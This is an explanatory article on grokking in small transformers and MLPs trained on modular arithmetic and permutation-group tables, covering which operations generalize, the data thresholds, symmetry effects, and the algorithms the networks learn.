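# Which operations grok: how generalization depends on the task in Power et al.'s experiments

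## The operations Power et al. tested and what happened on each

Grokking is a pattern of delayed learning in neural networks. The network first gets all of its training examples right while doing little better than chance on examples it has not seen. Much later, sometimes after a thousand times as much training, it starts to generalize, meaning it gets unseen examples right too, often all of them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), working mostly at OpenAI, named the effect in *Grokking*, using very small networks and problems. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) still defines it in much the same way, as generalization that comes long after training has stagnated.

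Power et al. trained networks on thirteen operations, each of which combines two symbols into a third. The networks generalized on most of them after training on only part of the cases. They never generalized on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the cases.

### The task and the network

Addition modulo 97 adds two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and keeps the remainder after division by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. Its operation table has the possible first numbers down the side, the possible second numbers along the top and an answer in each of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. The experimenter trains the network on a random share of the cells, called the training fraction r, and uses the rest as the test set. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, and Huh (2025), in *Discovering Group Structures via Unitary Representation Learning*, calls it binary operation completion.

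The network has less information than a person looking at the same grid, because it receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or size. The symbols for 60 and 61, for example, don't show that the numbers are consecutive. Permutations are also given as arbitrary symbols, not written out as rearrangements. The network can learn about a symbol only from the equations that contain it. Random guessing fills in about 1% of the blanks correctly.

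Power and colleagues used a tiny transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It had two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads and about 400,000 parameters outside the symbol embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each symbol). Each equation is a string of five tokens (x, the operation sign, y, the equals sign and the answer), and only the answer counts toward the score. They trained the network with AdamW, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. On one of the permutation tasks, it more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried.

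In the main comparison, Power et al. trained each network for at most 100,000 optimization steps. For each operation and training fraction, they trained three networks from different random starting points and averaged their best test accuracies.

The best-known graph from the work comes from a different setup, division modulo 97 with half the table used for training. Training accuracy is close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but the network shows hardly any generalization before 100,000, and test accuracy takes nearly a million steps to catch up. For that run, Power and colleagues raised the limit to a million steps and switched weight decay off to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Long delays were typical only near the smallest training fraction that worked. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. So when an operation "generalized" in the main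 comparison, the network filled in the table within 100,000 steps, whether or not it did so after a long delay.

### What happened on each operation

Three of the tasks use S5, the set of all 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The first combines two rearrangements by doing one after the other, written x∘y. The other two are x∘y∘x⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x, and x∘y∘x. S5 is a group under ∘, which means that the operation is associative ((x∘y)∘z always equals x∘(y∘z)), an identity element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Addition modulo 97 also forms a group, but subtraction does not, since (5 − 3) − 1 is 1 while 5 − (3 − 1) is 3. *Learning words in groups* (2025) treats x∘y∘x⁻¹ as a natural extension of ordinary group multiplication.

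Power and colleagues published their measurements as curves of accuracy against training fraction, without a list of thresholds. In words, they report the following. (An operation is symmetric if x∘y = y∘x.)

| Operation | Cells in the table | Symmetric? | Outcome within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y (mod 97) | 9,409 | yes | Generalized; symmetric operations tended to need less data than relatives such as x − y |
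| x − y (mod 97) | 9,409 | no | Generalized, with about as much data as x/y |
| x · y (mod 97), zero excluded | 9,216 | yes | Generalized; same tendency, compared with x/y |
| x/y (mod 97), y not zero | 9,312 | no | Generalized, with about as much data as x − y |
| x/y if y is odd, otherwise x − y (mod 97) | 9,409 | no | Generalized |
| x² + y² (mod 97) | 9,409 | yes | Generalized |
| x² + xy + y² (mod 97) | 9,409 | yes | Generalized; same tendency, compared with the next row |
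| x² + xy + y² + x (mod 97) | 9,409 | no | Tended to need more data than the row above |
| x³ + xy (mod 97) | 9,409 | no | Plotted without comment |
| x³ + xy² + y (mod 97) | 9,409 | no | Did not generalize at any fraction up to 95% |
| x · y in S5 | 14,400 | no | Generalized |
| x · y · x⁻¹ in S5 | 14,400 | no | Plotted without comment |
| x · y · x in S5 | 14,400 | no | Plotted without comment |

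Power et al. report that the network failed to generalize on "some operations" but name only one, x³ + xy² + y. They say that "intuitively more complicated and less symmetrical operations" generally take more data. This is a fair description of the curves, but it explains little, because intuition is a poor guide to which operations are complicated for the network.

### One table under several names

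Multiplication looks harder than addition. To a network that sees only arbitrary symbols, the two can be the same task.

Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is equivalent to adding exponents modulo 6. The first six powers of 3, starting with 3¹, are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 modulo 7. Every nonzero number appears exactly once, so each can be identified by its exponent. The powers then repeat, so the number 1 has exponent 6 or, equivalently, 0. For example, 2 · 6 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7. The exponents of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add to 5, the exponent of 5. Similarly, 4 · 5 = 20, which is 6 modulo 7. The exponents of 4 and 5 are 4 and 5, which add to 9, or 3 modulo 6, the exponent of 6.

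Every prime p has a primitive root, a number whose powers modulo p run through all the nonzero remainders (for 97, one is 5). Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo p is therefore addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols relabeled, and Power and colleagues point out that the network cannot distinguish the two. Division corresponds to subtraction in the same way, and in their experiments x/y and x − y did need about the same amount of data. Division modulo 97 corresponds exactly to subtraction modulo 96, and they ran subtraction modulo 97, but the difference should hardly matter at these sizes.

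The exponent trick renames symbols in the same way for the rows, the columns and the answers. An isotopy is a broader kind of renaming that may permute the row, column and answer labels independently, and two tables related by one are called isotopic. Power and colleagues compared x + y with x − y, x · y with x/y, and x² + xy + y² with the same expression plus x, and found that the symmetric member of a pair tended to need less data, even though the two members of each pair are isotopic. Relabeling every column y as −y turns the addition table into the subtraction table, and relabeling y as 1/y turns multiplication into division, zero aside. For the quadratic pair, x² + xy + y² + x equals u² + uv + v² + 32 modulo 97, where u = x + 33 and v = y + 32, so shifting the rows, columns and answers turns one table into the other.

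The two tables have the same pattern, so the extra data isn't needed to learn a more intricate one. The tables differ in whether their rows and columns carry matching labels. Matching labels help a transformer because it uses the same symbol for 5 on the left and on the right. Power et al. suggest this when they call the effect partly a matter of architecture. A transformer can learn a symmetric operation by ignoring the positional embedding, the part of the input that marks which symbol came first. A network that ignores order and has learned the answer to 5 + 9 gives the same answer to 9 + 5, so when half the table is used for training, this alone is enough to answer about half of the test set.

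### A rule stitched together from two others

The most unusual operation on the list divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. With x = 1 and y = 2, the answer is 1 − 2, which is 96 modulo 97. With x = 1 and y = 3, it is 1/3, which is 65 because 3 · 65 = 195 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Of the 97 columns in the table, one for each value of y, 48 use division and 49 use subtraction. The symbols given to the network don't indicate whether a number is odd, so it has to learn which rule applies to each column. It also has to treat x as a position on one cycle for division and on a different cycle for subtraction.

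The network also generalized on the rule that combines subtraction and division. Power and colleagues conclude that generalization can happen even for operations that have no clean interpretation in terms of groups or rings (a ring is a system with both an addition and a multiplication, like the whole numbers). The conclusion holds, but this rule is a mild example because both of its parts are very regular. Subtraction and division are each a group table with the columns relabeled. Huh later reused Power and colleagues' operations and found that transformers have a bias toward simpler operations, but no particular bias toward groups.

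### The rule that was never learned

On x³ + xy² + y, the networks fitted their training equations but failed to generalize to the rest, even at a training fraction of 95%, where a network sees roughly 8,940 of the 9,409 answers and has to predict only about 470. Power and colleagues judge that the networks had memorized the training data, and that to such a network the data might as well be random.

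The experiment establishes only that the network did not generalize on this polynomial within the budget of those runs. It does not establish that training would fail with every optimizer and every budget, or that no setting of the network's weights would produce the right table.

It is very unlikely that the networks failed to generalize because they couldn't represent the full table. They reached full accuracy on their training entries, and they have about 400,000 parameters for a table of 9,409 entries. In a separate test, Power and colleagues scrambled the answers of up to 3,000 training equations for one of their operations, and the networks still fit every training equation, including the scrambled ones. A network that can store thousands of arbitrary answers could presumably store this whole table if trained on all of it.

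*Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) describes 585 runs on 39 functions modulo 97, using a specially built network that provably cannot represent some of them. On those functions, accuracy stays at chance, about 1%, even on the training data. The paper classifies these runs separately from runs that fit the training data but fail on the test data. Power et al.'s polynomial belongs in the second group.

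It is less clear whether training could ever succeed. The division run would have looked like a failure if it had been stopped at 100,000 steps, so failing to generalize by then doesn't show that a network never would. Power and colleagues also tuned their settings on modular addition and on S5, not on the polynomials. They found that networks generalized only when the learning rate was within a fairly narrow range, so settings chosen for addition may be bad for a cubic.

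However, later attempts with other setups have also failed. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) gave a one-layer transformer three times the budget, and with 90% of the table in training it reached only 18% on the test set. Networks without attention can also generalize on one polynomial and fail on a similar one. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), a network trained on half the table for (4x + y²)³ modulo 97, which has the separable form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), got the whole test set right. Adding the term xy to the polynomial lowered test accuracy to 2.27%, though training accuracy was 100% in both cases. One unlucky choice of learning rate probably doesn't explain all these results. A longer run or a better optimizer might still produce generalization on x³ + xy² + y, but the difficulty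 seems to lie largely in the operation.

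## How much of the table each operation needs

How much data an operation needs depends on how long the network trains. Power and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2022 on the product in S5. They raised the training limit to 500,000 steps, trained seven networks at each training fraction and recorded the median number of steps to 99% test accuracy. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised that median by 40–50%. The networks still fitted their training data within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so nearly all the extra time went into generalizing.

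If that rate held over ten percentage points, training time would grow by a factor of between 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 29 and 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. Tripling the number of steps would save only about three percentage points of data. So the threshold fraction, the smallest training fraction tested at which an operation generalizes within the budget, depends only weakly on the budget. A somewhat longer run wouldn't close a gap between 30% and 80%, unless the harder operation follows a very different curve. Power and colleagues report a similar exponential pattern on every task that generalized, but they give the rate only for S5.

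Newer measurements suggest the curve is this steep only near the threshold. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, trained a small transformer on multiplication modulo 97, once at each of four training fractions. It took 15,800 steps to generalize from 20% of the table, 3,800 from 30%, 3,000 from 40%, and 3,100 from 50%. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, covered fractions from 30% to 97% with MLPs, plain networks without attention. Training time fell roughly as the inverse square of the training fraction (the fitted exponent was −2.04), so doubling the data cut the time to about a quarter. The exponents were −1.95 for addition modulo 113 and −2.12 for division modulo 97.

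On Kataria's curve, training on 29% of the table instead of 30% takes about 7% more steps, compared with 40–50% more on S5. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the networks and operations differ. Kataria also fitted the curve only to runs that generalized, which excludes those that would have needed more than the limit of 150,000 steps.

### Thresholds for different operations

In 2024, Furuta and colleagues compared 35 operations modulo 97 on the same one-layer transformer. They tried training fractions from 0.3 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, with three random starting points each and up to 300,000 steps. Twenty-two of the operations generalized at 0.3, the lowest fraction tested, so their true thresholds may be lower. The table gives a selection.

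| Operation (mod 97) | Threshold fraction | Test accuracy at the highest fraction that failed |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.3 or less | – |
| a · b | 0.3 or less | – |
| a² + b² | 0.3 or less | – |
| (a + b)³ | 0.3 or less | – |
| ab + a + b | 0.3 or less | – |
| ab + b | 0.5 | 9.7% at 0.4 |
| a² + ab + b² | 0.8 | 74% at 0.7 |
| a³ + ab | 0.9 | 16% at 0.8 |
| a² + ab + b² + a | none found | 67% at 0.9 |
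| a³ + ab² + b | none found | 18% at 0.9 |

Random guessing would score about 1%, so even the networks that failed to generalize had usually learned something. A polynomial's degree is a poor predictor of how much of the table it needs. Networks generalized on (a + b)³ and (a + b)⁷ with 30% of the table, but needed 80% for the quadratic a² + ab + b².

Furuta and colleagues tested whether some polynomials are harder to generalize because they produce certain answers more often than others, which could leave the training and test sets with different mixes of answers. On 100 random splits at a training fraction of 0.3, they measured how evenly the answers were spread in each set and how far the two sets differed. Neither measure differed significantly between operations that generalize easily, such as a² + b², and ones that don't, such as a³ + ab, so the explanation has to lie in how the answers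 are arranged in the table.

### What symmetry is worth

When a network trains on a random fraction r of a symmetric operation's table, the training set contains the mirror image (b, a) of about a fraction r of the test cells (a, b). A network that has memorized the training set and learned only that order doesn't matter should therefore get about that fraction of the test set right.

The results for a² + ab + b² come close to this. At training fractions r of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, test accuracy was 34%, 47%, 56%, 65% and 74%, which is four to seven points above r. The nonsymmetric a² + ab + b² + a reached only 4.8%, 8.2%, 10%, 13% and 17% at the same fractions. Networks trained on the symmetric version seem to have mostly copied answers from mirror-image cells when given less than 80% of the table, and to have learned the rest at 80%. This is an inference from the published accuracies,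 since Furuta and colleagues did not sort the correct answers by whether the mirror image was in the training set.

The same polynomial has another symmetry that the networks apparently did not use. Changing the sign of both numbers leaves a² + ab + b² unchanged, so most cells have the same answer as three others, (b, a), (−a, −b) and (−b, −a). With 30% of the table in training, the probability that at least one of the three is in the training set is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but the networks' accuracy was 34%. Swapping the operands doesn't depend on what the symbols stand for, but to use the sign change a network would first have to learn which symbols are negatives of each other.

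Furuta and colleagues' network can learn especially easily that swapping the operands doesn't change the answer. It has no positional embedding, so it can tell the operands apart only because it produces its answer at the position of the second one. However, *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) reports that transformers and MLPs trained on group operations learn some notion of this symmetry, called commutativity, but not a robust one.

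Other regularities in an operation also affect generalization. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) covers a broader family of multiplication rules, including the multiplication of complex numbers whose parts are remainders modulo 7. Changing one of the numbers that define such a rule could greatly lengthen or shorten the delay before generalization. Among the rules compared, networks generalized most readily on those that were associative and had no identity element.

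### Same table, different threshold

Renaming the elements in an operation's table doesn't change the table's pattern, so comparing the operation with a renamed version shows how much of the difficulty comes from the labels.

ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. Adding 1 to every symbol, in both operands and in the answer, turns its table into the multiplication table. Because this renames both operands in the same way, the two tasks are identical to the network. As expected, both generalized at 0.3.

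ab + b equals (a + 1)b, which is also multiplication, but with only the first operand renamed. It needed 0.5. With one embedding per symbol for both positions, a transformer has to treat the symbol for 5 as a 6 when it comes first and as a 5 when it comes second. In ordinary multiplication there is no such mismatch.

The same account fits x² + xy + y² and x² + xy + y² + x. Their tables differ only by a shift of 33 in x, a shift of 32 in y and a shift in the answers. If the shifts in x and y were equal, the two tasks would be the same to the network. The shifts differ by one, and this was enough to prevent the second operation from generalizing even at 0.9, while the first has a threshold of 0.8.

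Losing the symmetry between a and b accounts for some of the extra data needed in these pairs, but probably not all of it. (a − b)⁴ is symmetric, because the even power removes the sign, and replacing b with −b turns it into (a + b)⁴. Yet the network generalized on (a + b)⁴ with 30% of the table, while its average accuracy on (a − b)⁴ stayed between 85% and 92% until it had 70%.

Furuta and colleagues also trained new networks with frozen embeddings from a network that had already learned another operation. With embeddings from addition, a network generalized on 2a + b after training on 0.3 of the table, compared with 0.5 when trained from scratch. This suggests that a large part of learning an operation is finding a suitable shared embedding. The benefit was smaller for ab + b, whose threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.4 with embeddings from multiplication.

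Not every pair shows a gap. a − b is addition with b renamed, and both operations generalized at 0.3, as did (a − b)² and (a + b)². These experiments would not show a difference below 0.3, and Power and colleagues, who tested smaller fractions, found that subtraction tended to need more data than addition. Still, some renamings seem to increase the data needed much less than others.

The published thresholds suggest, but do not establish, that part of the "difficulty" comes from sharing one embedding between two positions. This could be tested on the two-layer network analyzed in *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024), which has separate input weights for the two operands. The paper proves that renaming the first operand, the second operand and the answer independently does not affect gradient training on such a network. The proof is for modular addition, but the argument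 doesn't rely on the operation being addition. On this network, ab + b should therefore need exactly as much data as ab, and the two quadratics should need the same amount as each other. If gaps remained, the shared embedding could not be the cause.

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, measured how far a network's predictions violated the symmetries of its task during training, and found that test accuracy rose as the violations shrank. They also count x − y as symmetric, because x − (−y) = y − (−x). This symmetry depends on renaming y as −y, so a network can use it only once it has learned which symbol is −y.

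### Does division require learning inverses?

Golwala also timed three operations modulo 97 at a training fraction of 0.3. Addition took 4,400 steps, multiplication 3,900 and division 9,100. According to Golwala, division is slower because the network has to learn modular inverses, a "substantially harder algebraic structure."

Division is multiplication with the second operand renamed, so this explanation is weak. Modulo 97, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by its inverse, 49, so the column for 2 in the division table is identical to the column for 49 in the multiplication table. With separate embeddings for the two positions, a network would not need to compute inverses, because it would learn what each column does, as it would for multiplication.

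The inverse matters for a transformer because the symbol for 2 has to act as 2 on the left and as 49 on the right. The same kind of mismatch occurs in ab + b, which involves no division. Power and colleagues also found that x − y and x/y need about the same amount of data, which supports this explanation because subtraction doesn't involve modular inverses.

The slowdown is probably real, although the figure for division comes from a single random starting point. In a separate experiment, Golwala trained eight networks on multiplication, and they took between 4,200 and 5,900 steps, well below 9,100.

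### An operation that depends on the modulus

Furuta and colleagues repeated some experiments with other primes. With 90% of the table used for training, a³ + ab generalized modulo 97 but not modulo 59 or 113. The size of the prime can't explain this, because 97 lies between 59 and 113.

One arithmetical difference between the moduli might matter. The number 1 has three cube roots modulo 97 (1, 35 and 61) but only one modulo 59 or 113. Since 35³ = 1 and 35 · 61 = 1 modulo 97, replacing (a, b) with (35a, 61b) leaves a³ + ab unchanged. Nearly every cell in the table for 97 therefore has the same answer as two others, (35a, 61b) and (61a, 35b), while the tables for 59 and 113 lack this symmetry.

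No experiment has tested whether the networks use this symmetry, and the accuracy at lower fractions is evidence against it. At a training fraction of 0.8, at least one of the two companions is in the training set with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96%, but test accuracy was 16%. If the networks use the symmetry, they seem to learn it only when almost the whole table is available. All three moduli may also have thresholds near 0.9, with the threshold for 97 just below 0.9 by chance.

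### Why there is a minimum at all

A network can't complete a table from a handful of cells, because it can learn about each symbol only from the equations that contain it. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, if an element was missing from training, no model could reliably predict that combining it with the identity leaves it unchanged. Seeing every symbol once is still not enough, and there are three theories of how much more data a network needs.

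*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studied ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, without a modulus. The model gives each number a trainable embedding, adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, which outputs the answer. If the training set contains both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, the decoder has to output 14 for both. If the decoder also gives different answers for different embedding sums, the embeddings of 6 and 8 must have the same sum as those of 5 and 9.

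Every such pair of training examples adds one linear equation. When there are too few equations, many irregular arrangements of the ten numbers fit the training data equally well. Once there are enough, the only solution is to place the numbers at equal intervals along a line, which lets the network add any pair correctly. Liu and colleagues calculated that this happens at about 40% of the data, and networks they trained changed behavior at about the same point.

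Because a + b and b + a count as one example, 40% means 22 of 55 sums. A random quarter of the cells in a full 10 × 10 table would also cover about 22 of them. The theory also explains why training takes longer near the critical fraction. The embeddings line up at a rate that is zero below that fraction and increases as data is added above it.

For modular addition, Mohamadi and colleagues find that the minimum share of the table a network needs changes during training. Early on, the weights have barely moved from their random initial values, and the network behaves as if it were combining a fixed set of features. Because training treats addition and all its renamed versions alike, the same features would have to work for every version. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a network in this state needs at least a constant fraction of all p² cells to reach a low squared error, however large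 p is. The proof leaves open whether the same holds for the share of answers the network gets wrong.

The network later leaves this state and learns features suited to the task. Solutions that fit the training data by a wide margin, relative to the size of their weights, then generalize from roughly p^(5/3) cells, ignoring logarithmic factors. This fraction of the table, 1/p^(1/3), shrinks as p grows and is about 22% for p = 97. However, the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so the agreement with measured thresholds may be a coincidence.

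*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) covers group operations more generally, again with a two-layer network. For a group with M elements, about d² · M log M cells are enough to keep the generalizing features stable during training. Here d is the size of the matrices needed to represent the group elements so that multiplying them matches the group operation. For commutative groups such as modular addition, d is 1, so the required fraction of the table falls as (log M)/M. Tian's experiments on modular addition and on combinations of cyclic groups followed this curve.

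For commutative groups, the bound is close to the minimum, because it takes about M log M randomly drawn cells before every row has at least one. For M = 97, that is around 440 cells, or 5% of the table. For S5, the bound is too loose to be useful. Its largest matrices have d = 6, and 36 · 120 · log 120 is about 20,700, which is more than the 14,400 cells in the table. Power and colleagues' networks learned the table from less than a third of its cells.

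All three theories rely on the structure of addition or of groups. They give no minimum for a² + ab + b², a³ + ab or a³ + ab² + b, which are among the operations that needed the most data in Furuta and colleagues' experiments.

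## The algorithms networks learn when they succeed

For several operations, researchers have worked out how the weights of networks that completed the table produce the answers. On modular addition, the network represents numbers as angles and adds the angles. Networks use the same method with relabeled symbols for multiplication and some polynomials, and a version with matrices instead of angles for S5.

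### Adding with angles

Imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. Turning the hand by a marks and then by b marks leaves it at a + b, and a full turn brings it back to zero, just as taking the remainder does. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this kind of calculation in a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo p = 113 from 30% of the table. It has three steps:

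1. The embedding turns a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, and does the same for b. At frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves the hand k marks.
2. The middle of the network multiplies these values together, using the identities cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v and sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v. The result is the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
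3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score, which is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the frequencies. A cosine is at most 1 and reaches 1 at an angle of zero or a whole number of turns, so every term is largest when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the best wrong answers. For k = 1, it scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answers, which are 16 away from it, would score about 2.6.

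The evidence for this algorithm is strong. Sums of these five cosines account for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some networks, MLPs with one hidden layer, use nearly all the available frequencies, and that changing the training settings can change the circuit a network learns. The paper proposes that these different circuits all implement a single abstract algorithm.

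### Weights written down by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for weights that add correctly without any training. The network has two layers, and each hidden unit squares its input. Every unit has a frequency k and three phases (fixed shifts of the angle), φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. Write

A = 2πka/p + φ₁, B = 2πkb/p + φ₂, C = 2πkc/p + φ₃.

The unit receives cos A from the first number and cos B from the second, and its weight to answer c is cos C. Squaring the input gives

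(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

Multiplying by cos C then splits each cosine into two. For example, cos(A + B) becomes ½cos(A + B − C) + ½cos(A + B + C). Only the A + B − C term is useful, because it compares a + b with c. Its phase is φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃. Gromov draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random for each unit and sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, so this phase is zero and the term becomes ½cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

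Every other term keeps a random phase. For instance, the term with A − B − C has phase −2φ₂, and the term with 2A − C has phase φ₁ − φ₂. With N hidden units, the useful terms add up to N/2 at the right answer. The terms with random phases are positive about as often as negative, so their sum grows only like √N and hardly matters in a wide enough network. At wrong answers the useful terms also cancel, because the units cover the full range of frequencies.

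Trained networks come close to this solution. Gromov found that φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clusters around zero after training with either plain gradient descent or AdamW. Training also coordinates the phases of different units, which cancels the unwanted terms better than random phases do.

### Changing only the lookup

The network's first layer is a lookup table with one entry for each symbol. To compute x² + y², it can store the angle for 25 in the entry for 5, and do the same for every other symbol. The rest of the network stays the same, and no part of it has to square anything. This works for any sum of a function of x and a function of y.

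For (x + y)³, the input lookup is the same as for addition, but the output lookup changes. Gromov's formula gives answer c the output weights that addition would use for the cube root of c. Modulo 97, every nonzero cube has three cube roots, so a formula that picks one root gets only about a third of the cases right. For (x + y)², Gromov reports about half. Adding up the output weights for all the roots of c fixes this, because c then gets a high score whichever root x + y is. Trained networks must learn something equally effective, since Furuta and colleagues' networks learned both (a + b)² and (a + b)³.

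Multiplication needs new lookups on both sides. Multiplying nonzero numbers amounts to adding their exponents, so each number gets the angle for its exponent (its discrete logarithm) on a cycle of length p − 1. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives the weights. Zero has no such exponent, so it gets a separate hidden unit that responds only when an input is zero and contributes only to the score of the answer zero. In networks trained on half the table modulo 97, the weights showed the same periodic pattern when the numbers were sorted by exponent.

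Furuta and colleagues had come to a different view of multiplication. In their Fourier analysis, which measures how strongly each frequency appears in the weights, addition used a few frequencies and multiplication used all of them about equally. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that this spread came from listing the numbers in their usual order, which makes a wave that is regular along the exponents look like noise.

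Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113. With the numbers in exponent order, its embedding had only four main frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56). In that order, 496 of its 512 neurons had more than 85% of their Fourier energy at a single frequency, while no neurons did in the usual order. Frequencies 2, 8 and 56 give c and −c the same score, so the network depends on frequency 47 to tell them apart. Nguyen found sparse frequencies for ten primes, and for about 80% of the random starting points tried at 113.

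### Two accounts of S5

Adding angles gives the same result in either order, but the result of composing permutations can depend on the order, so adding angles cannot represent composition in S5. Multiplying matrices can, because the product can also depend on the order. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination.

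Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and then multiply the product by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The score of c is the trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the angle method is a special case of this method.

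On S5, the network studied relied on two representations. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. The other is the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The closest wrong answers agree with the right one on only three of the five objects. They differ from it by a single swap, so they have the opposite sign, and the sign representation lowers their scores. The two representations explained about 85% of the variance in the network's scores.

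Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and described a different algorithm. One of their example neurons checks whether ab, which means b followed by a, sends object 5 to position 1. If b sends object 5 to position m, then a has to move whatever is in position m to position 1. The neuron adds two numbers, one from each permutation:

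| Position m | Number from a, if a moves m to 1 | Number from b, if b sends 5 to m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The sum is zero only when both permutations have the same m, which means that ab sends 5 to 1. Any other sum rules this out. The neuron outputs zero for negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. Checking all 25 combinations of object and position identifies the permutation by elimination. Permutations that send a given object to the same place form a coset, and the neuron treats all members of a coset alike.

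In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both descriptions fit the individual neurons. The matrices of the standard representation shuffle five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A neuron reads off one coordinate of a shuffled vector. This number comes from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and it depends only on where one object goes, as Stander and colleagues observed. Neither group had fully explained how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues found neurons for every pair of vectors and showed that these neurons together favor the right answer.

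Wu and colleagues tested the coset explanation and their own by turning each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without running the network on every pair of permutations. They trained 100 networks on S5. The program based on their own explanation proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every pair. It proved nothing for about half, and many of those turned out to deviate from the explanation. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. The program based on cosets alone proved nothing for any network, but this is weak evidence against the coset explanation, because the proofs may have failed only because the method was too crude.

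More recent experiments show that these features cause generalization. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the S5 table to calculate which features a network needs before training any networks. These features take up 16 of the embedding's 120 dimensions, one for each entry of a 4 × 4 matrix. When they restricted the embeddings to these features, the median time to generalize fell from 64,050 steps to 150. When they kept only features that separate odd permutations from even ones, the networks got 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, the number they had calculated in advance.

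### Expressions that use an element twice

Power et al. also trained networks on x·y·x⁻¹ and x·y·x in S5, where x appears twice. *Learning words in groups* covers such expressions, though its published results are for smaller groups. On S4, the group of 24 permutations of four objects, a two-layer network trained on 70% of the table for x·y·x reached a median test accuracy of 98%.

The paper represents the operation's table as a cube of zeros and ones, with a 1 at position (x, y, c) wherever c is the answer for x and y. Any such cube can be written as a sum of terms of the form f(x)g(y)h(c), and in a simplified version of the network each hidden unit supplies one term. Memorizing the table takes one term per cell. Expressions in a group often need far fewer, because most combinations of representations contribute nothing. For example, x·y·x is an odd permutation whenever y is, because the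 signs of the two copies of x cancel. The terms that track the sign therefore don't need to depend on x.

Training may not find a compact solution even when one exists. Jeong and colleagues also tried x⁻¹·y⁻¹·x·y, and neither ordinary training nor seven published methods for speeding up grokking led to generalization within their budget.

Networks trained on plain group operations generalize very reliably. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained two-layer transformers 20 times on each of nine tasks. Six were group operations, including S5, with half of the operation table used for training. The other three were multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, with 30% of the table used for training. Of the 180 runs, 179 generalized. The exception was a run on the 32 symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon. Apart from zero in the multiplication tasks,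 all nine tasks are groups, and five are modular addition with the symbols renamed, so the result is weak evidence about polynomials such as x³ + xy² + y.

### Moving parts between networks

Furuta and colleagues used Fourier analysis to study networks trained on simple polynomials and found mixtures of the patterns for addition and multiplication. For a² + b², the output weights used few frequencies, as in addition, while the embedding used many and consisted mostly of cosines. A changed input lookup would produce this pattern, because the embedding would then hold functions of a², which are the same for a and −a and so contain only cosines. For (a + b)³, where only the output lookup has to change, the embedding used few frequencies.

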